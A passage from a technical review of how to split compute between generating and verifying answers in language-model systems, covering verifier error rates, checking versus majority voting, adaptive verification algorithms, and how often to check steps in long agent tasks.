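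These figures are compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding of more "false positives" among weaker models. Their term refers to the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, while the figures above are shares of *wrong* programs that the tests accept. Suppose a weak model gets 10% of programs right and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program and accept wrong ones at the rates above. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model is still the better choice, but the tests catch a much smaller share of its errors.

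Language-model checkers have the same weakness. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, solved problems and checked one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. The comparison used problems on which every model gave at least one wrong answer, so the gap didn't arise simply because the stronger models failed on different problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot. Strong models were more likely to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

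A better checker doesn't necessarily increase the return on more checking. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when checking strong models' answers, because neither helped much.

Upgrading the producer may therefore reduce losses less than the lower error rate suggests. In the code example, the agent gets 20% of changes wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those, so 4% of all changes are missed errors. If a new agent gets only 10% wrong but the reviewer catches just 60% of its errors, missed errors are still 4% of all changes. The operator would see fewer rejections and might conclude that the product had become safer.

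Recalibrating checkers that give a score can remove much of the problem. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 16 of 19 scoring models passed wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than those from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when both were held to the same fixed threshold. When each producer had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did so, about what chance would produce. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so catching a better producer's errors requires better tests.

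## Splitting a fixed budget between attempts and checks

An operator with a fixed budget for a task can make more attempts or check each attempt more thoroughly. More attempts raise coverage, and more checks improve the odds of picking a correct attempt. For mathematics problems, the operator can also skip the checker and submit the final answer that most attempts agree on, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. The votes here come from the attempts, not from checkers as in the voting described earlier. This method does well when wrong attempts scatter over many answers, but badly when they share the same one.

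### Checking against voting at equal compute

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared voting with a checker that reads an attempt, works through it in writing and ends with a yes or no. An attempt's score is the probability the checker gives to "yes", averaged over several checks, and the system submits the attempt with the highest score. The same model, or a version of it with extra training, does the checking, so compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens written. If the system makes S attempts, checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as an attempt, the total cost in units of one attempt is

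C = S(1 + λV)

Voting has V = 0, so it uses S units of compute. Singhi and colleagues set λ to 2 for models trained to check, whose checks tended to be longer than the solutions, and to 1 for models that were only instructed to check.

Earlier studies usually compared checking with voting at the same number of attempts, which makes checking look efficient because it leaves out the compute used by the checks. With 32 checks per attempt, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, matched voting with a quarter as many attempts. By the formula, however, four attempts with 32 checks each use as much compute as 260 unchecked attempts, and voting would need only 16 attempts to do as well.

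At low budgets, voting did better than checking at equal compute for every model tested. The table shows the extra compute that checking needed to match voting's best result, and to beat it by the margin shown.

| Model | Problems | Compute to draw level | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH (school competition problems) | 8 times | 3.8%, at 128 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 (a harder school competition) | 16 times | Nearly double, at 256 times |
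| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, at 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, at 64 times |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, at 16 times |

Checking does better than voting at high budgets partly because voting stops improving. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, voting accuracy levelled off at around 128 attempts. A checker can still help then because it can pick out a correct answer that only a few attempts reached. The benefit was largest on the hardest MATH problems, where checking solved up to 30% more than voting.

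The compute formula counts only the tokens the model writes. A checker also has to read the attempt, so including those tokens would favour voting a little more.

These multiples depend heavily on the checker. Singhi and colleagues found that a trained checker needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* gives another example from the Putnam100 benchmark. At about 128,000 tokens per solution, with false rejections limited to 5%, repeated overall verdicts caught 41% of wrong solutions, while searching for specific errors caught 86%. Adding a trained model to confirm those errors raised this to 95%. An operator who already uses a lot of compute on repeated verdicts may therefore gain more from changing the type of check than from shifting compute between attempts and checks.

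### Why the checking share can rise when attempts grow faster

Once the budget is large enough to make checking worthwhile, the operator has to choose the number of attempts (S) and the number of checks per attempt (V). Singhi and colleagues tried many combinations with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and fitted curves to the best ones. The best S grew as C^0.57 and the best V as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. They conclude that attempts should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as checks per attempt.

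It is easy to misread this as advice to spend a shrinking share of the budget on checks. V is the number of checks *per attempt*, so the total number of checks is S × V. The checking share is

λV/(1 + λV)

S cancels out, and the share rises whenever V does, no matter how fast the number of attempts grows:

| Checks per attempt | Checking share if λ = 1 | Checking share if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
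| 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 89% |
| 8 | 89% | 94% |
| 32 | 97% | 98% |

Checks can take up nearly all of a large budget even when the number of attempts grows faster than the number of checks per attempt. For example, suppose one check per attempt is best at some budget, with λ = 2. If the budget grows tenfold, the fitted exponents multiply attempts by 3.7 and checks per attempt by 2.5. The total number of checks grows about ninefold, and their share of the budget rises from 67% to 83%. Another tenfold increase brings it to 92%.

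The formula also implies that voting, with no checking, is the best method at low budgets. When checking becomes worthwhile, its share of the budget jumps to at least 67%, because every attempt gets at least one check and a check is twice as long as an attempt. An operator can reach a share between zero and 67% only by using a checker that uses less compute or by checking only some of the attempts.

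Very uneven splits also did poorly in a system that uses a checker to steer unfinished attempts. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) kept the number of separate attempts multiplied by the number of candidates per step at 36, and usually got the best results with six or nine attempts.

### Cheap scores combined with votes

A generative checker writes out its reasoning, while a discriminative checker reads the attempt once and outputs a single number. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminative checker with 1.5 billion parameters and used it on solutions from a model with 32 billion. The checker reads only the finished solution and skips the long reasoning that led to it.

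For 32 attempts at an AIME 2025 problem, the average costs were:

| | Arithmetic operations | Time on one Nvidia H100 chip | Checking share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the attempts | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds | |
| Scoring each attempt once | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds | 2% |
| Two written checks of each attempt | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds | 76% |

The small checker was not good enough to use alone. Choosing the attempt it scored highest gave the right answer on 60.8% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 66.6% for voting. The chance that a wrong attempt gets a very high score grows with the number of attempts.

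Combining the scores with the votes worked better than using either alone. One method adds up the scores of all the attempts that reach the same answer. If five attempts reach answer A with an average score of 0.3, and three reach answer B with an average of 0.7, B wins by 2.1 to 1.5. This method solved 68.8% of the problems. A variant that averages the scores and penalises answers with few votes solved 69.1%. That was 2.5 points more than voting alone, and it used 2% more compute. On GPQA, the science questions, the gain was 2.1 points, even though the checker was trained on mathematics problems.

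Montgomery and colleagues also compared the combined method with Heimdall, a generative checker built from the same 32-billion-parameter model as the producer. The combined method's small checker did better at every budget below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem, which is enough to make and score about 34 attempts. Above that, extra attempts added little and Heimdall's written checks did better, much as in the comparison with plain voting.

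The largest reported advantage, 15.3 percentage points, is for a time limit of about 14 minutes per problem. The measured times suggest this is because the chip could make and score 16 attempts in 14 minutes, but only two if each attempt got two written checks. With two more minutes, there was time for four attempts with written checks, and the advantage fell to 2.8 points. At equal compute instead of equal time, the advantage was 6.1 points at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and 2.5 points at twice that.

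Generative checkers can also save compute when the operator uses them to decide whether to make more attempts. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a trained checker with 8 billion parameters scores two attempts, and the producer makes more only if the checker judges both wrong. With Qwen3-32B as the producer, this solved 77% of AIME 2025 problems with 75% of the tokens that voting used. Since the checker is a quarter of the producer's size, the saving in compute was probably larger than the saving in tokens.

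### Checking only the promising attempts

A score that takes little compute to produce can also help the operator decide which attempts to put through a check that takes much more. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* derives the best way to do this when the more compute-intensive check is always correct and the operator continues until an attempt passes.

Let g be the cost of making and scoring one attempt, c the cost of the expensive check, and h the probability that an attempt with a given score will pass. Let J be the expected cost, under the best policy, of starting from nothing and continuing until an attempt passes. An operator who has just seen an attempt's score has two options:

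- discard the attempt and start again, at an expected cost of J
- check it, at an expected cost of c + (1 − h)J, since a failed check leaves the operator back at the start

The check is the better option when hJ is greater than c, or

h > c/J

This is a break-even probability, much like Deming's break-even defect rate. J can be found from the fact that a new attempt costs g and gives the operator the option of a check. The option is worth hJ − c when that is positive and nothing otherwise. Under the best policy, its average value equals the cost of an attempt:

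g = E[max(hJ − c, 0)]

where E stands for the average over all the scores an attempt might get.

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and a check costs $10. One attempt in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of passing, and the others have a 5% chance. An operator who checks only the high scorers needs an average of 20 attempts and two checks to get one that passes, which costs $40. The break-even probability is then $10/$40, or 25%, so the low scorers aren't worth checking. Checking every attempt would cost $116 on average.

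If a check cost only $1, the break-even probability would fall to 4.75%, and the operator should check everything, at an average total cost of $21. The checking share is 50% in both cases, though the operator makes few checks when they are expensive and many when they are cheap.

The break-even probability also depends on how hard the task is. Hard tasks have a large J, so an attempt we would discard on an easy task may be worth checking on a hard one.

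In practice the operator doesn't know h or J for a new task. The paper's algorithm needs only the assumption that attempts with higher scores are at least as likely to pass. It works in rounds:

1. Make a batch of attempts, score them and add them to a pool of unchecked attempts.
2. Check the highest scorers in the pool, up to a limit, and stop if one passes.
3. If none passes, start another round with a larger batch and a higher limit.

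When a check takes as much compute as ten attempts, the rule for setting batch sizes gives 8 attempts and up to 6 checks in the first round, 32 and 12 in the second, and 64 and 24 in the third. Both numbers then double each round. Easy tasks finish early, so the larger batches go to hard tasks. The paper proves that the algorithm's expected compute use is never more than 154 times that of an operator who knows h and J. That guarantee is too loose for budgeting, but the algorithm did much better in tests.

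The tests compared the algorithm with fixed plans, which use the same number of attempts and checks for every problem. The problems came from HMMT, a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The fixed plan that solved every problem with the least compute used 2.9 times as much as the algorithm on HMMT and 5.5 times as much on LiveCodeBench. That single plan had to work for ten different random orderings of the attempts. The table instead uses the best fixed plan for each ordering, chosen with hindsight, which is a tougher comparison for the algorithm and lowers the ratios to 2.5 and 5.1. The table's last row is calculated from the others.

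| Average per problem | HMMT, adaptive | HMMT, fixed | LiveCodeBench, adaptive | LiveCodeBench, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 274 | 439 | 140 | 473 |
| Checks | 155 | 416 | 61 | 332 |
| Cost, in attempts | 1,819 | 4,597 | 748 | 3,788 |
| Checking share | 85% | 90% | 81% | 88% |

With the same average budget as the algorithm, the best fixed plan succeeded in 74% of HMMT trials and 88% of LiveCodeBench trials.

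The saving may have been larger on LiveCodeBench because the low-compute score was better at telling correct attempts from wrong ones there. On average, a correct attempt outscored a wrong one on the same problem 87% of the time, compared with 60% on HMMT and the 50% expected by chance.

These savings apply only to problems the producer could solve. The tests left out 33 of the 60 HMMT problems because none of 512 attempts was correct. The algorithm would never stop on such a problem, so a real operator would need to set a compute limit, and the compute used before reaching it would reduce the savings. The amount of compute needed for a check was also an assumption. When a check was assumed to take as much compute as one to 30 attempts, the saving over the tougher fixed plan ranged from 2.4 to 2.7 times on HMMT and from 3.3 to 6.7 times on LiveCodeBench.

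Knowing in advance how hard each problem is would save even more compute. An operator who could sort the problems into ten levels of difficulty and apply the best fixed plan to each level would use about half as much compute as the algorithm on HMMT and 63% as much on LiveCodeBench. Nobody has that information before starting, but an operator with good records of similar tasks might be able to estimate difficulty well enough to get some of the savings.

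### Planning from a small trial

When the checker makes mistakes, a passing attempt may still be wrong, and the best plan depends on the checker's error rates as well as on costs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tests a planner that estimates these rates from a small trial. In a typical test, each candidate model attempts half of the available tasks 32 times each, and someone labels every attempt right or wrong. The planner puts the results into the success formula from the previous section, adjusted for correlated errors, and picks the plan with the highest predicted success. The paper then measures how well that plan does on the other half of the tasks.

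The paper measures this by regret, the number of percentage points by which a plan falls short of the best plan in hindsight. The table compares the planner with several fixed rules, averaged over a range of budgets. (A dash means that the paper didn't test the rule there.)

| Rule | MATH, simulated checker | CodeContests, real tests | MATH-500, model judges | GPQA, model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
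| Planner | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Strongest model | 12.35 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Most accurate model for its cost | 19.81 | 3.74 | – | – |
| Exponents from Singhi and colleagues | 11.95 | – | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Generation only | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Maximum checking | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The "generation only" rule still gives each attempt one call to a judge, while "maximum checking" gives it nine. A call uses as much compute as an attempt in these tests, so checking takes 50% of the budget under the first rule and 90% under the second. The lower share was close to ideal on MATH-500, where the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. On GPQA, extra calls helped, but using nine at every budget was still worse than using one, because it left too little compute for attempts.

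The 12-point loss for "strongest model" on MATH is less relevant to real operators because the smallest budgets are too small for even one attempt by Llama-3-70B, so the rule submits nothing and scores zero. With the same budgets, the planner makes three attempts with the 8-billion-parameter version and solves 36% of the problems. The exponents from Singhi and colleagues did badly on MATH for the same reason, since the test paired them with the most accurate model. Their study concerned one model that writes its own checks, so this tests whether the exponents transfer to other settings and doesn't contradict the original result. On CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, the planner's lead over "strongest model" was small enough that it could be due to chance.

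The planner can do well even with inaccurate forecasts. On MATH, its worst forecast at each budget was off by an average of 11 points, but most of that error was common to all the plans and didn't change their ranking. However, it needs a realistic model of the checker. When the planner assumed independent errors, regret on MATH rose from 0.54 to 1.69 points.

The trial also takes substantial resources. On MATH, five models each made 32 attempts at 64 problems, for a total of 10,240 labelled attempts. A trial of that size is small for a company that handles millions of similar tasks but too large for one that handles a few hundred.

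### When a single attempt shouldn't face a filter

The paper also tested the planner on coding agents, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from open-source projects. A 32-billion-parameter agent from the R2E-Gym project produced the fixes, and a language model checked them by estimating the probability that each was correct. Submitting a single attempt without a check solved 32.5% of the problems. When the system submitted the fix only if the checker gave it a probability of at least 50%, success fell to 25.1%.

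The checker rejected about 23% of the correct fixes, and with only one attempt there was no other fix to submit. The planner skipped the checker for one attempt, used a lenient threshold for two, and used a stricter one for four or more. Its regret was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for a constant threshold of 50% and 3.58 for never using the checker. This low regret depended on accounting for the checker's greater leniency on easy problems. A version of the planner that ignored this had a regret of 2.36, hardly better than the constant threshold.

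Thresholds also sometimes leave the system with nothing to submit. Always submitting the highest-scoring fix did better than any of the three thresholds tested, by 4.4 points with 16 attempts.

In all of these results, a wrong fix counts as no worse than no fix. If wrong fixes do harm, the filter may be worthwhile even for a single attempt. If we assume that it also blocks half of the wrong fixes, it would prevent about 34 wrong fixes per 100 problems and lose about seven correct ones. It would then be worthwhile whenever a wrong fix does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good.

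### Stopping early and sharing the savings

Making a fixed number of attempts per task is wasteful if the system submits a random accepted attempt. Once the checker has accepted one, more attempts at that task don't make the submitted answer more likely to be correct. The operator can stop there and save the money or spend it on tasks that still have no accepted attempt.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* simulates both options for CodeContests, using measured success and error rates. Stopping at the first accepted attempt gave about the same success as the full plan and saved from 5% of the budget when budgets were small to 25% when they were large. Moving the savings to unsolved tasks and choosing the model for each new attempt based on results so far raised success by an average of 0.56 percentage points. At a budget of 256 units per task, success rose from 15.3% to 16.0%. Most of the gain came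 from stopping early, and switching models added little.

Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, report much larger gains from a similar idea. Their method makes a few new attempts at every open task in each round and closes a task when its best attempt scores above a threshold. On MATH-500 it raised accuracy by up to 11 points over an equal split of the same budget. They assume the scores are accurate, which makes it safe to close a task early. The gain on CodeContests was small for a different reason. Most of the tasks there were never solved by any model, and moving compute to an impossible task doesn't help.

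Stopping at the first accepted attempt makes a false acceptance more harmful if the operator would otherwise have compared several accepted attempts and chosen the best. An operator with a reliable score may therefore want to keep generating attempts after the first acceptance on important tasks.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are well behind those of late 2026. The comparison of voting with checking and the tests of the planner mainly used Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 models from 2024. The adaptive algorithm's main tests used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The formula for the checking share and the break-even rule don't depend on the model, but the multiples of 8 and 128, the exponents and the best thresholds do, because they depend on how quickly extra attempts find correct answers, how long checks are and how often the checker is wrong.

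Some of the benchmarks have also become too easy to show much benefit from checking. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested the 2025 model Qwen3-14B on 100 problems from MATH-500. The model's first answers were already 96.7% correct. A system that checked each step and withheld doubtful answers raised this to 98.5%, but answered only 87% of the time.

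In the same study, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison between checking and voting with newer models on GPQA, where 56% of the first answers were correct. The checking system used Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and wrote about 45,000 tokens per question, as many as eight or nine ordinary attempts. The researchers compared it with a vote among eight attempts, which gave an answer only when enough attempts agreed. Each method answered 35% of the questions. Checking was right on 87.6% of the questions it answered and voting on 82.9%, but with so few questions the true difference could be anywhere from 8 points in favour of voting to 19 in favour of checking. A vote among 30 attempts answered 41% of the questions and was right on 92.7% of those, using 57% more tokens than the checking system.

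The checking system used part of its budget on answers that were never checked, because it has to rewrite each answer as a series of steps before the judges can assess it. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of the 88 completed problems ended with a failed rewrite and never reached a judge. A more reliable rewriting stage might change the result of the comparison.

More capable models still have trouble judging their own work. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) separates the error in how models rank their own solutions into random variation between checks, which shrinks with more checks, and bias, a consistent tendency to score certain wrong solutions above correct ones. Extra compute reduced the bias at first, then stopped helping, and the paper estimates that bias would make up 91–99% of the remaining error at very large budgets. The bias persisted in Gemini 3.1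 Pro, a far stronger model than those in the earlier experiments.

A stronger checker avoids some of this, but it may be more useful as the producer. On questions about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found cases where the checker did at least as well by answering the question itself as by choosing among a weaker model's answers. Answering directly also took less compute, because the checker didn't have to read the candidates. Checking was worth the compute only when voting still left room for improvement and the checker was both clearly stronger than the producer and from a different model family.

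Voting is possible only when attempts with the same answer can be matched. Gupta and colleagues limited their comparison to GPQA because its answers are letters, which a program can count without deciding whether two differently written answers mean the same thing. Two correct code changes or research reports are rarely identical, so an operator choosing among several needs some kind of check even on a small budget. The evidence that voting beats checking at low budgets therefore doesn't apply to the software team in the running example, but the evidence for using scores that take little compute and for checking only the promising attempts may still apply.

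## Where to place checks in a long task

Most of the experiments so far checked finished answers. In a task with many steps, an early error can spoil all the work built on it, so an early check can prevent wasted work as well as catch the error. But every check uses compute, and most checks find nothing wrong.

Suppose an agent writes a plan for $1 and then spends $30 carrying it out. The plan is wrong 10% of the time, and the agent makes no other errors. A final test reveals any bad plan, and the agent then starts again. A good result costs $31/0.9 on average, or $34.44. If the agent runs a perfect $1 check on the plan before carrying it out, the average falls to $2/0.9 + $30, or $32.22. If it runs the same check when only $3 of work remains, the average is $35.22, which is more than with no check. The earlier break-even rule roughly applies here, with the cost of the remaining work replacing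 the loss L.

### Inspection stations in factories

Factories face the same choice when a product passes through several stages. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, from 1966, models a factory that can inspect any number of items in a batch at each stage. Under certain conditions, the best plan is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it at each stage, much as in Deming's rule. The stages still have to be planned together, because inspection at one stage changes how many defects reach the next. The usual method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last stage, finding the cheapest choice at each stage given the best choices after it.

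Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, applied this method to inspectors who make mistakes. At each stage, a single cut-off usually separates the conditions in which the factory should inspect from those in which it should not, but they found exceptions.

Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems*, looked for the inspection plan with the lowest cost per good unit accepted by the customer. Under some conditions, the inspectors' known error rates greatly affected how many inspection stations the factory needed and where to put them. Random variation in the inspectors' performance made little difference. If this carries over to AI, an operator should worry more about a checker's average error rates than about its consistency. But a language model may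 miss the same kind of error at every stage, which is different from random variation.

### How often to check

When all the steps are alike, the only question is how many to do between checks. Suppose each step fails with probability q, a check costs as much as c steps, and the agent redoes the whole block of k steps if the check fails. One attempt at a block costs k + c and succeeds with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so the agent needs 1/(1 − q)ᵏ attempts on average. The expected cost per good step is therefore

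(k + c)/(k(1 − q)ᵏ)

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive this formula for language-model agents. To find the best k, take the logarithm, which is ln(1 + c/k) − k ln(1 − q), and set its derivative to zero. Since −ln(1 − q) is close to q when q is small, the best k satisfies

k² + ck ≈ c/q

For a check that costs as much as one step, the formula gives these costs, measured in steps:

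| Steps between checks | Cost per good step if 1% of steps fail | Cost per good step if 0.01% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | 1.11 |

With a 1% failure rate per step, the agent should check about every 10 steps and spend about 10% of its budget on checks. With a 0.01% rate, it should check about every 100 steps and spend about 1%. The interval doesn't need to be exact. At the 1% rate, checking every five steps or every 20 uses only 4–6% more compute than checking every 10. But if the agent left all the checking to the end of a 1,000-step task at that rate, only one attempt in 23,000 would succeed.

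When c × q is small, the best interval is close to √(c/q) and the checking share is close to √(cq). If the check takes four times as much compute, both roughly double, so the agent should check less often but devote a larger share of the budget to checking. At the 1% failure rate, a check that takes as much compute as four steps should come about every 18 steps and use 18% of the budget.

### What the rule assumes

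The stakes don't appear in this formula because it assumes a perfect check, which never lets an error through. The formula also assumes that:

- the agent redoes a failed block in full
- steps fail independently and at the same rate
- a check costs the same however long the block is

Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested the rule on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, and only 51 of 100 chains were correct without checks. For a check that takes 0.874 times as much compute as a step, the formula gives a best interval of 3.8 steps. In the experiment, checking every four steps used the least compute of any policy that met a target of at most 10% failures. It used the equivalent of 25.2 steps per chain, exactly as forecast, and one chain in 100 failed. When the researchers raised the compute for a check to the equivalent of four steps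 and then 16, the best interval among those tested rose to eight steps and then 16, also as forecast.

This is good evidence for the arithmetic, but the task was unusually easy to check. A program combined several steps into one formula and compared the results, so it could check a whole block at once without error, which few real tasks allow. The researchers counted each of these checks as using the same compute as a yes-or-no check by the model.

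The failure rate also varied between steps, but the effect of this is limited. If the rate always stays between two limits, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, the expected compute per good step stays between the formula's values at those limits. For example, if the rate stays between 0.5% and 2% and the agent checks every 10 steps, a good step takes between 1.16 and 1.35 units of compute.

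The assumption that every check takes the same amount of compute is a more serious problem. If a reviewer has to read all the work, the compute needed for a check grows roughly in proportion to the work's length. Checking less often then saves no compute on checks and leaves more work to redo, so it is best to check after every step. If a check takes as much compute as one step, plus half a step for each step it covers, the best interval at a 1% failure rate is about eight steps instead of 10.

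An imperfect check changes the problem most, because later steps build on the errors it misses. Suppose a 1,000-step task has a 1% failure rate per step, and a check every 10 steps catches 95% of bad blocks and never rejects a good one. If later checks can't find errors that an earlier one missed, the finished work has a 41% chance of containing an error. Checking every step instead lowers that chance only to about 40%, while raising the catch rate to 99% lowers it to 10%.

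Combining two kinds of check can help. In one of the paper's examples, 5% of steps are wrong. A cheap check costs 0.2 steps, accepts 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of correct ones. A perfect check of a whole block costs two steps. The table shows the best way to use each check, with the checking share calculated from the paper's formula:

| Policy | Cost per good step | Checking share |
|---|---|---|
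| Perfect check every 5 steps | 1.81 | 29% |
| Two cheap checks of every step | 1.63 | 29% |
| One cheap check of every step and a perfect check every 51 steps | 1.41 | 19% |

The low-compute check removes so many errors that the perfect check is needed only a tenth as often. Two low-compute checks without the perfect one leave up to a 5% chance of an error somewhere in the 1,020-step task, while combining the low-compute check with the perfect one leaves none. These figures assume that the low-compute check's mistakes are independent, which evidence on language-model judges makes doubtful.

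### Saving work more often than checking it

Supercomputers have a similar problem, because a calculation that runs for days will probably hit a hardware fault. Programs save their state at intervals so that they can return to it. In 1974 John Young found that the best period between saves is about √(2Cμ), where C is the time a save takes and μ is the average time between failures. The formula includes the 2 because a crash is detected at once and so loses half a period of work on average, whereas an error that only a check can find loses the whole block.

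Aupy, Benoit and colleagues studied these hidden errors in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013). When saving takes much longer than checking, it can help to check several times between saves, so that errors are detected sooner. When checking takes much longer, it can help to save several times between checks. In one example, a check takes 100 seconds and a save takes six, and the best pattern has one check for every three saves. If the check fails, the program goes back through its saved states, checking each one, until it finds a good one.

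A coding agent is usually in the second position, since saving a copy of the code takes almost no compute. It can save after every step even if it checks only every 20, and when a check fails, it can redo only the work after the last good copy. Finding that copy takes extra checks, and Aupy and colleagues suggest a binary search, which starts in the middle of the saved states and halves the range with each check.

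### Checks inside a mathematics solution

Language models can also use checks to steer a solution while they write it. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied how often these checks happen. Their system works on several partial solutions at once. The checker, a process reward model trained to score unfinished reasoning, picks the best B₁. The producer extends each by g − 1 steps (passages separated by blank lines) and then writes B₂ alternatives for the next step, and the checker scores the results. With g = 1 the checker scores every step, and with g equal to the number of steps in the solution it scores only finished answers.

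The compute for a solution of L steps is approximately

2B₁(L/g)[T(g − 1 + B₂)P₁ + B₂P₂]

where T is the number of tokens per step, P₁ is the number of parameters in the producer and P₂ the number in the checker. (L is a length here, not a loss.)

The main tests used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the producer and a checker with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers chose g for each level of difficulty using 250 separate problems, then tested it on MATH-500. Each entry gives accuracy and compute, in the paper's own units:

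| Attempts per problem | Tuned interval | Checking every step | Checking only finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 90.1%, 6,145 | 87.0%, 12,010 | 87.6%, 11,952 |
| 128 | 90.1%, 12,290 | 89.3%, 24,021 | 87.4%, 23,904 |
| 256 | 90.4%, 28,189 | 88.8%, 48,042 | 87.2%, 47,808 |

The tuned interval used about half the compute and was slightly more accurate. However, almost none of the saving came from running the checker less. The compute formula charges each check as if the checker processed a single token, so checks take less than 1% of the total for steps of 50 tokens. The saving came from writing fewer alternatives. With B₂ = 4, the system writes four candidate steps for each step of progress when g = 1, but only two when g = 3. The experiment therefore shows more about how often to branch than about what checks cost. (In running time, the checks did take a noticeable share.)

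The best interval between checks depended on the producer much as the simple rule predicts. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained for mathematics, reached its highest MATH-500 accuracy with a check every three steps. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker general model, did best with a check at every step. Within MATH-500, harder problems also needed more frequent checks. But on the still harder AIME problems, less frequent checks tended to do better at medium and high budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that those problems benefit from a broader search or that the checker's scores for single steps are less reliable there, neither of which the simple rule takes into account.

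At high budgets, a checker with 7 billion parameters used every two steps also did better than the small one used at every step. This fits the idea that a better check that uses more compute should run less often.

### Choosing which steps to check

Checking at fixed intervals ignores that some steps are much more doubtful than others. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) describes a system that directs checks to particular points in a solution. At each point, the producer generates several possible next steps. Simple rules discard those that are malformed or contradict something already established, and a small model ranks the rest. The system then sets how many of them to send to the checker.

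Qu added these parts one at a time, using Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 500 MATH problems:

| System | Checker calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every proposed step | 64 | 45.0% |
| Discard invalid steps first | 58 | 47.6% |
| Also rank the steps and check a fixed number | 54 | 51.8% |
| Also vary the number checked | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The full system was 10 points more accurate than checking everything, with 30% fewer calls. (The 44% reduction given in the abstract doesn't match the table.) Better placement of checks may not explain the whole gain, because the ranking could also help the system choose among steps that pass. The call counts also leave out the training of the ranking model, which required the checker to label every valid candidate at each point the system visited.

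The rule for varying the number of checks treats a wide spread of scores as a sign of uncertainty, which is puzzling because the hardest choices are usually between candidates with similar scores. The results suggest that selective checking can work, but they do not show that this rule is the best way to decide where to check.

### Agents that work for hours

An engineer at Anthropic describes a system in which one agent plans an application, another builds it, and a third tests it by clicking through it as a user would. With Claude Opus 4.5, the tester graded every stage of the build. One game-making program took ten stages, and the tester had 27 criteria for one of them. Building it this way cost over 20 times as much as using a single agent, but the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls.

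When Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the engineer removed the stages and moved testing to the end of the build. The new model could work coherently for more than two hours without them. A music program built this way took about four hours and $124, and the tester still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline or record sound. The engineer concluded that testing is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. This agrees with the rule that a lower failure rate justifies longer intervals between checks, but the evidence is one person's experience with a few programs.

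In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a larger experiment at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Hundreds of agents spent a week building a web browser and saved up to about 1,000 changes an hour. When agents could save only completely correct changes, one small mistake could halt the whole system because many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. A central agent that controlled the quality of all changes also became a bottleneck, and the team removed it. Errors then stayed low and steady because other agents soon fixed them. Lin suggests a final round of repairs before release.

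Two of the simple rule's assumptions fail here. A check makes other agents wait, so its total burden is much larger than the compute it uses. And an error doesn't ruin all later work if another agent can repair it easily. The browser was a research project that Cursor never meant outsiders to use, so a team building a product might tolerate fewer errors.

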